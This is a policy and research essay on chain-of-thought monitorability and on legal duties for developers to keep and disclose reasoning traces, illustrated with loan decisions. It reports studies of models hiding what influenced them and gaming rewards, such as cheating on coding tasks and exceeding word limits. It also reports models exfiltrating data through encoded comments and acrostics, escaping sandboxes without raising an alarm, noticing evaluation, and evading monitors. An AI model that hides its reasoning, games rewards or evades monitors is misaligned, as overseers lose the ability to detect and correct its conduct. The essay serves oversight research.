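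At the Fed, the people who did the extra homework were the ones who spoke. With an AI model, the developer's staff would do any extra homework, so the discipline effect would appear in their work. A regulator who wanted to know whether a duty to keep and disclose traces had improved behaviour should therefore look at the staff's testing and the faults they fixed before release. If traces began to quote more figures, as the Fed's transcripts did after 1993, that might only mean that training had rewarded figures.

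The Fed's rule also differs from most duties that a legislature might impose on reasoning traces. It made the record public, but only after five years, and nobody faced a fine for what they had said. An inspector with confidential access might read a trace within weeks and use it in a penalty case. The Fed studies cannot show whether confidentiality or the threat of a penalty would affect a developer more.

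The brokers' rules are closer to that arrangement, but some conversation still moved outside the record. The equivalent for a developer would be a model that does more of its reasoning internally, or a component whose working notes the law doesn't mention.

The Bank of England's rate-setting committee met over two days, with free discussion on the first and mostly prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank agreed to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve of this division because people who must explain themselves in public have a reason to prepare, while their earlier discussion can remain tentative. A reasoning trace is more like the first day's discussion. By the same logic, a lender would have to publish or send out its considered explanation of a decision, but the model's working notes would stay confidential.

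Researchers could study how publication affected the Fed only because its archive began before anyone expected its contents to be published. AI developers may now hold similar records in the traces their models wrote before any law required disclosure. If a legislature had developers preserve a sample of those traces before it announced a wider duty, researchers would have a baseline to compare with later traces. They would still have to separate the law's effect from ordinary changes in the models, much as the Fed researchers had to account for the economy.

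## Experiments on what reasoning traces reveal

Requiring developers to keep reasoning traces is justified only if the traces are good evidence of what the model did and why. Researchers test this by setting up situations where they already know the answer, then checking whether a reader could work it out from the trace. Their results suggest that a trace stating an improper aim is strong evidence against the model, but that the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence in its favour.

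### Hints planted in the question

In the simplest experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C when it sees the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) and found that when models followed a hint, they usually didn't mention it.

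Models differ greatly in how often they disclose that a hint changed their answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence in 59% of such cases, so a reader would have found no description of it in about four cases out of ten. A DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the influence in only 7%.

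Traces still reveal more than answers do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to models whose raw traces anyone can read. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed more than half of the cases in which the trace revealed a hint's influence. This supports keeping traces as well as answers, since a lender's refusal letter is much more like an answer than a trace. But in 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint.

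Models may also acknowledge some kinds of hint more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If lending models behave similarly, they might leave a postcode out of their reasoning traces because it helps to predict who will repay, though this is a guess based on one model and one kind of puzzle.

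Traces can also be unfaithful when researchers plant nothing in the question. One test is to ask whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers and ask again. A model that answers yes both times, with a plausible argument each time, cannot have relied on both arguments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies on standard questions and found that reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

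A less obvious weakness of hint experiments is that they can show how often a hint changes a model's answer, but not which answers it changed. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20 times in 100 without the hint and 60 times with it. If the hint never steers the model away from that answer, it caused 40 of the 60, but there is no way to tell which 40. Now suppose a reader finds signs of the hint in 30 of the 60 traces. All 30 might come from the 40 answers the hint caused, or only 10 might, with the other 20 coming from answers the model would have given anyway. The reader has therefore caught between 25% and 75% of the answers the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds of this kind. Similarly, an investigator examining a single refused loan cannot tell from such experiments whether a factor that raises the refusal rate caused that refusal.

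### Reading traces against reading actions

OpenAI built a wider set of tests in December 2025, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. The researchers vary what the monitor can see to compare monitors that read the trace with monitors that read only the actions and the answer.

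The tests fall into three families:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems that have only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something that the researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task that it could not complete honestly.

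A monitor could catch every real case by flagging everything, so the score has to penalise false alarms. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which ran six of these tests on 12 models, scores outcome-property tests by the geometric mean of the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears. OpenAI reports the square of that mean, which is the product of the two shares. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72 on OpenAI's measure. One that flags everything scores zero on both measures because it clears no innocent cases.

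Monitors that read traces did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that read only actions and answers. Monitors also did better with longer traces. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. A lender choosing between models might accept the extra computing.

The results were much worse for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On one test, monitors could learn very little from the traces. This resembles the lending problem, because sycophancy can change a model's judgement without adding any steps that the model needs to write down.

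OpenAI also tried asking the models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the new reasoning traces than when they saw only the new answers. So questioning a model afterwards may be more useful than the LIBOR comparison suggested, provided the investigator can read its reasoning as well as its reply. The results are preliminary, and this method also requires a working copy of the model.

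### Whether a person could follow the trace

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used an AI grader to score reasoning traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A trace in random characters would score 0 for legibility, while a clearly written trace that skips several important steps would score about 2 for coverage.

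To check the grader, the researchers encoded some good traces, translated some into an invented language and deleted steps from others. The scores fell as expected. They then graded five models on hard science, mathematics and reasoning questions, and converted the average scores to percentages.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
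| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores are excellent, but they come from cases unlike most of those an investigator will examine. Emmons and colleagues graded traces only when the answer was correct, because a model that cannot solve a task may write a confused trace, and they did not want to measure ability. They also chose only hard tasks, on which the model needs to write out its reasoning. An investigator will mostly read traces from decisions that went wrong, many of them easy ones.

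The researchers make clear that the scales do not test faithfulness either, so a loan trace could get full marks on both scales even if the applicant's religion had changed the decision. A high legibility score also does not mean that the reasoning is sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reached the right answer to school mathematics problems through invalid steps, especially on harder problems, although nothing in the experiment gave them a reason to hide anything.

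### What current models leave out

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the December 2025 tests were repeated on Astra, monitors learned less from its traces than from those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. The main reason is that Astra writes less. Its traces were more often empty or nearly empty, and the short ones tended to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. Most of the gap disappeared when Astra wrote at length. Requiring developers to keep traces would not solve this problem, because a lender, for example, could comply fully by storing empty ones.

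Trace length was only part of the explanation. In Patient Opinion, a test on health questions, the planted material shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer traces gave a rationale that looked independent of that material. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a cheating workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more likely to call it a way around the restriction. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment, but an inspector who wasn't a programmer could easily miss the cheating.

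Astra did better than Sol when monitors saw only actions and answers. Some of that improvement was real, since Astra's final answers in the Patient Opinion test acknowledged the planted material more often. But in a test where both models smuggled out confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it hid them clumsily, in obviously encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. A good score means that the monitor caught the model, but it doesn't show whether the model was trying to hide.

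The UK AI Security Institute sees the same trend across several companies' models: *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and found a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved so many of the tasks.

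Both estimates are longer than the time a person needs to compare an applicant's debts with a limit, so a model like Astra could probably decide the loan without writing out any reasoning.

Event logs are not a safe substitute for reasoning traces. The institute also had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. One was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

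Models have also gained more control over what they write in their traces. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models could do little to shape their traces on request, but Astra can do much more, and it sometimes evaded monitors when instructed to. It showed no sign of hiding the reasoning it needed for a task in unrelated text, so monitoring still offers some protection on hard tasks. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

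### Summaries in place of the original

Few researchers have tested whether a trace summary preserves the evidence found in the raw trace. METR (2026) found that access to GPT-5's raw traces raised monitors' detection rate for bad behaviour by more than 50 percentage points, while summarised traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped much less. The summaries may have dropped the useful parts, but other differences between the two models could also explain the gap. A fair test would give monitors the raw and summarised versions of the same traces.

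*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found in a small comparison that raw traces were about five times as long as their summaries, and that the summary for one mathematics problem contained no mathematics. Lawmakers who accepted summaries in place of raw traces would therefore be taking a considerable risk with little evidence to support the choice.

### What an investigator would not know

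Experimenters know what influenced the model because they planted it, and they can tell the monitor what to look for. An investigator begins with a bad outcome, has to think of the possible causes, and may never think of the right one.

Test conditions can also change how models behave. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that AI agents wrote noticeably less when told that a monitor was watching. Laboratory results could therefore understate how frank traces are in ordinary use. But a well-known disclosure law might remove that difference if models came to assume that an inspector would read everything.

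Real incidents avoid the artificiality of experiments, and METR's investigators learned a great deal from the traces of the Hugging Face attack. But nobody has a complete list of what the agents were trying to do, so nobody can calculate what share of their goals the traces revealed.

Knowing the outcome can also mislead a reader. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI monitors to find errors in reasoning, with and without a trusted reference answer. The reference answer raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces caught and the share of sound traces cleared, from 0.637 to 0.796, where guessing scores 0.5. Nearly all of the gain came from traces that ended in a wrong answer. When the reasoning was faulty but the answer was right, the monitors did no better with the reference answer than without it.

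When the researchers then gave monitors a false reference answer that contradicted a sound trace, the share of sound traces flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor wrongly identified a particular step in the middle of the reasoning as the mistake. The study did not test human readers, who may be prone to the same error.

An investigator who knows that a loan decision caused harm may likewise find fault with harmless sentences in the trace. Prat's theory suggested that regulators should wait for outcomes before examining traces. They can still guard against hindsight bias by having someone who doesn't know the outcome read the trace first.

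### Frank traces and clean ones

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows why a trace that reveals a bias is much stronger evidence than one that shows none. In an invented set of 10,000 loan refusals, the applicant's religion changed the decision in 1,000. When religion changed the decision, the trace gives it as a reason 20% of the time. When it didn't, the trace still appears to give religion as a reason 0.2% of the time, perhaps because of clumsy wording.

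An inspector would then find 200 frank traces among the 1,000 tainted refusals and 18 among the other 9,000. A frank trace therefore raises the probability of discrimination from 10% to 92% (200 of 218). Of the 9,782 clean traces, 800 also come from tainted refusals, so a clean trace lowers the probability only to about 8%.

Let *h* be the chance that the trace cites the unlawful factor as a reason when that factor changed the decision, and *f* the chance that it appears to cite the factor when the factor didn't change the decision. A trace that appears to cite the factor multiplies the odds of discrimination by *h*/*f*, here 100. A trace that doesn't cite it multiplies them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*), here about 0.8. The lack of a citation is good evidence against discrimination only if *h* is close to 1, meaning that the model nearly always writes down the unlawful factor when it changes the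 decision.

| Invented case (10% before reading) | *h* | *f* | After a frank trace | After a clean trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 0.2% | 92% | 8.2% |
| Model nearly always writes the factor down | 90% | 0.2% | 98% | 1.1% |
| Inspector's search raises many false alarms | 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |
| Model rarely writes the factor down | 2% | 0.2% | 53% | 9.8% |

The experiments give little reason to assume a high *h* for lending. The comparable figure in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues was 12.4%, so 20% is generous. The value of *f* depends partly on the inspector. A crude search for the word "religion" would also flag a trace containing a reminder to ignore the applicant's religion, which would make a flagged trace much weaker evidence.

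A lender might respond by producing thousands of traces that don't mention religion. These traces are not independent tests, because they all come from the same model. If the model tends to leave religion out, every trace will omit it for the same reason, so thousands of traces provide little more evidence than one.

The inspector can get better evidence by changing the inputs, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with their paired applications. If religion had no effect, about as many of the changed decisions should favour one religion as the other. A split of 75 to 25 in 100 changed decisions would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Testing 20 factors at the usual 5% level should produce one false alarm on average even if none of them has an effect, so the researchers, who tested many factors, required stronger evidence for each one.

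Under their definition, a factor can count as unmentioned even if some traces cite it, as long as fewer than 30% do. They also applied the method to hiring and university admissions. It can reveal a pattern of discrimination even when no trace from the disputed decisions shows any sign of it, but it can't establish why a particular applicant was refused. To find that out, the inspector would have to rerun that applicant's file many times, changing only the religion.

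Traces are probably more useful for finding ordinary mistakes, such as the lending agent's guess about income. Rerunning the file with a different religion would not expose that error, and comparing refusal rates would probably miss it too, but anyone who read the raw trace would see it at once.

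## Experiments on training models to produce acceptable traces

Training can leave a model's decisions unchanged but make it less likely to write down a factor that affected them, even if the developer didn't intend this. The trace may change because the developer penalises certain wording, or because a grader (software that scores the model's work during training) sees the trace by mistake. Training that rewards only the answers can also change the traces.

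### Penalising what the trace says

Much of the worry about clean traces comes from an experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. They found that penalising a model for writing down bad intentions could make its misconduct harder to see without stopping it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) explains that a model may learn to satisfy a grader that reads its traces by omitting the incriminating thought. Because of the 2025 finding, OpenAI has a policy against directly grading traces.

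In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pass the visible tests on programming problems without triggering a monitor that read its traces. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests and didn't admit it. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating answers and 2.9% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a flag at those rates roughly halves the odds that the model cheated, so an inspector would have done better to ignore the flags. The researchers chose this version because it concealed its failures, so it is an extreme case of how uninformative traces can become and doesn't show what usually happens.

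They then trained the model again to make its traces informative. The model wrote several traces for each problem, each followed by an answer. A trace earned more reward if its answer was more likely to follow from it than from the other traces. The training used no monitor, so the model could not learn to write traces that would get past one. Afterwards the monitor flagged 37.4% of the cheating answers and 3.9% of the others, so a flag raised the odds that an answer was cheating nearly tenfold. Anwar and colleagues point out that a model can improve on such tests by admitting more or by behaving better. Both may have happened here, since this version also solved more problems properly than the others they compared.

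Training on traces can help, depending on what it rewards. *Learning to Be Monitored* describes three ways to teach models to disclose what influenced them. In one, a copy of the model receives private guidance to describe how it used or rejected a hint, and the model then learns to write such traces without the guidance. All three methods generally raised the monitors' scores. On one set of logic puzzles, though, the score rose by 12 points under the most favourable reading of the data and fell by 6 under the least favourable, so the results don't show whether detection improved there. A law banning all training on traces would also ban these methods.

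### When a grader sees the trace by mistake

In December 2025, Anthropic amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its public account of how it tested the model, to clarify that it still did not train on traces (Anthropic, 2025). It later broke that practice by accident when training some models. With Claude Mythos Preview, a fault gave reward code access to the traces in about 8% of training episodes. The fault affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which estimate how much people would like a response.

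Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly affected Mythos's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test of whether a model could complete a second task unnoticed, Mythos succeeded 3.8% of the time with long traces, compared with about zero for earlier models. Mythos is also more capable than those models, and only a comparison with a version trained without the exposure could show whether the exposure or the greater capability caused the increase.

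OpenAI has published more evidence about its own accident, which it discovered with a new automated system. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's task attempts during the affected training. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI found that access to the trace made no easily measured difference to the grader's scores, and that the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and saw no effect, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

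Those checks would reveal a large effect, but Redwood describes a smaller one they could miss. If the model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marks down only those, the model might learn over a long training run to stop mentioning the goal, while its monitorability score would barely change. Redwood estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident suppressed something like this. That is low, but rare admissions are what an inspector would hope to find in an archive.

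Redwood Research also warns against focusing on these accidents, because ordinary training on answers may do more damage. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that this is the main reason Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to evaluate, and habits it learns there may carry over to the trace.

### Rewarding only the answer

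In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested what happens when a developer never grades the trace but rewards the wrong answers. They trained each of three open models twice on the same tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model earned the flawed reward for exceeding it.

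The models learned to do what earned rewards, but in their traces they mostly kept discussing the instructions. Some answers were three times as long as the word limit, even though the traces before them were about staying within it. In some programming runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The monitor flagged only 18% of the misconduct on average, and a more capable monitor did only slightly better than a weak one.

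Yan and Hewitt then tried to fix this by showing another AI model a selection of answers from the first round of training, with the reward each had earned, and asking it to describe what the reward favoured. They trained the original model again with that description added to half of its prompts, and it learned to state the aim in its traces even when the prompt lacked the description. The table averages the results over the three models. The monitor's score is the share of traces it flagged from models trained on the flawed reward, multiplied by the share it cleared from models trained on the correct one.

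| Task, and what the flawed reward favoured | Misconduct with correct reward | Misconduct with flawed reward | Monitor's score | Misconduct after repair | Monitor's score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write within a word limit; exceeding it | 0% | 100% | 0.32 | 78% | 0.68 |
| Compare two equally good answers; preferring the one from Google's Gemini | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 100% | 0.27 |
| Solve programming problems; passing only some of the tests | 14% | 62% | 0.17 | 60% | 0.82 |

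The repair made the traces much more revealing but hardly changed the models' behavior. The monitor now flagged 85% of cases, while misconduct fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of that drop came from one model on the word-limit task. The more revealing traces also led the monitor to raise more false alarms on the comparison task about models that had learned the correct reward.

The comparison task is the closest to lending. If a lender trained its agent to match the past decisions of loan officers who had marked down applicants from one district, the agent could learn to do the same while its traces discussed only debts and income, even though nobody at the lender or the developer had asked for a clean trace. The experiment is harsher than most real training, though, because the flawed reward contradicted the task's purpose every time. To test whether the effect depended on an open contradiction,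 Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the instructions. The monitor did no better on average.

Ordinary training with a sound reward can make traces more useful, at least for a while. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models with rewards only for accuracy and correct format, and tested how well a monitor could detect the influence of planted hints. On a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor's score rose by between 0.06 and 0.17 in the first 300 training steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a gain of 0.09 to a loss of 0.04. Training on following detailed instructions produced the largest early gains, while mathematics alone produced the later loss.

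Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers depended more on the traces than before. A monitor could therefore learn more from a trace even though the trace was no more faithful.

Training a model to save money can also alter its traces, since a developer pays for every token the model writes. Anwar and colleagues rewarded an open OpenAI model for reaching correct answers with less reasoning. After 200 training steps, its traces' combined score for legibility and coverage on hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method for making traces informative recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the savings. The loss is small, but it makes deliberate shaping harder to prove, because a developer whose traces had become short and bland could truthfully say it was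 cutting costs.

A model can also learn the style of its traces from its training examples. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that models trained on school mathematics solutions with a tenth of the tokens shuffled in certain sentences were nearly as accurate as models trained on sound solutions, although none of their traces passed a check for valid steps. A trace's coherence may therefore be partly a matter of style. Anthropic began Mythos's training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the oldest of these models had "some incentives to minimize harmful content in reasoning strings". A developer that stopped grading traces today could still pass on the effects of past grading by training new models on old transcripts.

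### Cleaner traces on request

The models OpenAI tested in March 2026 mostly couldn't tidy their traces on request, so a lender that wanted cleaner traces would have had to persuade the developer to retrain the model. That safeguard is weaker with GPT-6 Astra. Forkast, a news site, reports that the measure of how well a model controls its trace rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Anthropic also found some increase in Mythos Preview, but judged the ability "still low in absolute terms".

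A lender using a model like Astra might therefore get blander traces just by changing the model's instructions. The change wouldn't appear in any record of the developer's training, but it should appear in the lender's event log, because the log holds everything the agent received.

Astra's results also show how hard it can be to tell whether a model behaves better or just reveals less in its traces. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes from this and other tests that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what its developer and users intend, and that may well be right. But OpenAI also found that Astra puts less incriminating information in its traces, so if the flags depended partly on traces, this could explain some of the drop. Tests that check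 what a model did, such as hidden tests of its code or paired loan applications, don't have this problem.

### Keeping traces without training on them

No experiment has tested a legal duty to keep or disclose traces. In the studies of deliberate shaping, researchers applied the pressure themselves, so the results show what can happen if a developer trains on its models' traces, but not whether a law would lead it to do so. The drift under ordinary training would also make such a law harder to evaluate, because traces might get worse for reasons unrelated to the law after it took effect.

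Storing a trace affects later versions of a model only if someone uses the trace in training, either to assign rewards or as an example to learn from. If the developer kept the lending agent's guess, "Assume annual", for five years without using it in training, the next version of the model would be the same as if the developer had deleted the line at once.

The archive can influence training in less obvious ways than through a grader. Korbak and colleagues mention people who rate a model's answers with the trace in view. These raters may prefer answers that come with tidy reasoning, and later training then rewards the model for pleasing them. Korbak and colleagues also worry that if staff use traces to find and fix faults, the faults that survive will tend to be those the traces did not reveal. A regulator that read traces and ordered repairs would add to this effect.

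Developers can limit this by correcting the cause of a fault instead of the wording that exposed it. When Anthropic catches a model cheating in training, it aims to fix the reward or task that encouraged it. It also keeps some tests out of training so they can provide an independent check of the result.

An inspector could check for each kind of influence in a different training record.

| How traces could influence training | Record that would reveal it |
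|---|---|
| A grader scores them | The reward code, and a sample of the exact text each grader received |
| Human raters see them | The raters' instructions and a copy of what their screens showed |
| The developer selects examples with tidy traces | The selection rules and a sample of rejected examples |
| A new model learns from an older one | A list of the models whose transcripts the developer used |
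| Staff change the training, or reject a version, after reading traces | A dated log of each decision and the reason for it |

Some of these checks take little work. Redwood Research estimates that reading 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have exposed Anthropic's 8% fault. The chance of missing a fault that common in 100 samples is about 1 in 4,000. An earlier fault in Claude Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. A hundred random samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one. Even if the rate had been the full 0.01%, an inspector would have needed about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

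To detect rare faults, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes. Graders are somewhat inconsistent even when the trace stays the same, which can hide a small effect. Redwood thinks OpenAI's comparison of graders could have missed a grader that changed its score because of the trace 1% of the time. An inspector with these records could therefore establish that a grader had relied heavily on traces, but could not rule out a slight influence, which might matter in a very long training run.

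## What AI developers keep and disclose now

An inspector can check how traces influenced a model's training only if the developer has kept the records and is willing to show them. For now, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to keep these records and whether to show them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all let outside evaluators read raw traces, but they have generally moved towards giving everyone else a summary.

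### What customers can see

OpenAI set the pattern for disclosing traces in September 2024 with o1, its first model trained to write long ones. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a blog post from June 2025, reports that people using o1 saw only a summary of each trace. Businesses that built products on the model paid for every token of the trace but received neither the trace nor the summary.

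DeepSeek, a Chinese company, instead showed users everything its R1 model wrote, which proved so popular that Western companies came under pressure to follow. The post described Anthropic as the most open of the developers it compared, because Anthropic also showed full traces. But Anthropic switched to summaries with its new models in May 2025, though it told customers who needed raw traces that they could ask its sales team. Google replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries the same month.

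| Model | Date of release or change | What users saw | Who could store the raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | September 2024 | Summary, or nothing for businesses building on the model | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Raw trace | Anyone running or using the model |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Raw trace | Anthropic and its customers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | Summary | Google |
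| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Summary | Anthropic, unless it agreed otherwise with a customer |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Raw trace | Anyone running or using the model |

The switch to summaries also affects other developers. In December 2025, OpenAI compared its own models' monitorability with that of three outside models whose full traces it could access: Kimi K2 Thinking, a small DeepSeek model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then ten months old.

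The traces that the lender in the earlier example can keep depend on the model it uses. If it uses a closed model that returns summaries, only the developer has the raw trace. Anyone can download open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. If the lender runs one of these on its own servers, it can keep the full traces, and the developer never sees them. A retention duty would therefore have to cover both developers and lenders to capture the raw traces from both kinds of model.

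It is harder to establish how long developers keep raw traces. In their data policies, they generally promise to delete customers' data after a certain time, whereas a retention duty would require them to keep it. OpenAI has agreed to show outside evaluators transcripts from past runs, so it must keep some material from training and testing. But the evaluators would have difficulty finding out what the company had deleted.

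### An audit of three developers

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asked what a developer would have to publish for outsiders to tell whether its models' traces were still worth reading. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026.

Davies and Oliver Guest wrote the first version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference in July. It proposed four indicators and, separately, access to traces for outsiders. The November version makes access a fifth indicator and expands it to include details of the model's design, because of concern about looped layers, which let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

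Davies and Bearman treat monitoring as dependent on five conditions and chose one indicator for each. The model must need to write a trace to do complex reasoning. The trace must be readable and faithful. A monitor must be able to catch harmful conduct by reading the trace, and must do better with the trace than with the model's actions alone.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
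|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Raw traces and design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility score from 0 to 4, by type of task | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Scores on several kinds of test, before and after later training | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful conduct that gets past the monitor | Partial | Partial | Partial |
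| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the trace | Full | Full | Full |

No company reports every indicator, but each indicator has been reported by at least one company. The paper infers from this that reporting all of them is feasible. The ratings support a weaker conclusion, because uplift is the only indicator that any company reports fully. A "partial" rating can mean that a company tested only one subject, published the result in a research paper instead of the model's system card, or released summaries instead of raw data. Even for uplift, the companies use different tasks and measures, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

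The faithfulness indicator would require the most new work. Davies and Bearman want three kinds of test because a trace can be unfaithful in three ways. A model may settle on an answer and then make up a justification, which researchers can detect by planting hints. It may need to write something to think, even though the words don't describe what it is computing. To test for that, researchers alter or remove parts of the trace and see whether the model's performance drops as expected. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the trace without changing its apparent meaning should make the model perform worse. Running all three tests before and after the later stages of training would show whether that training had damaged faithfulness. None of the three companies publishes a comprehensive set of such tests.

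### What the shortlist leaves out

The authors chose the indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on five questions: how much it would reveal, whether a method exists to measure it, whether outsiders could verify the result, how easily a developer could collect it, and how willing a developer would be to publish it. One author assigned the scores and the other reviewed them. They then showed the leading candidates to about ten researchers, some of whom worked for AI developers. The authors defined only the scores of 1 and 5, so they advise readers to treat the exact rankings as a rough guide.

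Outside access to traces scored highest, with 22 points out of 25. Training pressure on traces scored only 12, although the authors gave it full marks for how much it would reveal and call it the best-documented cause of traces that hide misconduct. It lost points mainly because outsiders could not verify a company's account of it and because companies regard their training methods as highly sensitive.

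That is a reasonable way to choose what to ask of companies that are free to refuse, but a poor way to choose what a law should require, since a legislature can give inspectors the power to examine reward code even if the developer won't publish it. The earlier experiments suggest that inspectors would need training records to tell an honest clean trace from one that training had shaped. The 21 candidate indicators also don't cover how long a developer keeps its traces, so a company could score perfectly on all of them and still delete its archive each month.

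The detection indicator has a different gap. It measures how well a monitor does in tests, but Davies and Bearman leave aside whether the company runs that monitor on everything its models do. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring traces would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face attack if it had been running at the time. A company in that position could have published an excellent detection score and still missed the attack.

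METR's investigators could still read the agents' traces afterwards. Stored traces can be useful even if nobody read them when the model wrote them, which is a good argument for requiring developers to keep traces whether or not anyone monitors them live.

### What developers report about their newest models

Recent system cards give outsiders some idea of how traces are changing, though each company measures different things. OpenAI published the most detailed figures, which showed a large drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind calls the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", but it found the model's traces legible and informative and saw no sign that the model hid its reasoning without being prompted to.

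Anthropic scores its models on unfaithful reasoning as part of a wider automated audit of their behaviour. Davies and Bearman report that the audit consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning, although more powerful models do better.

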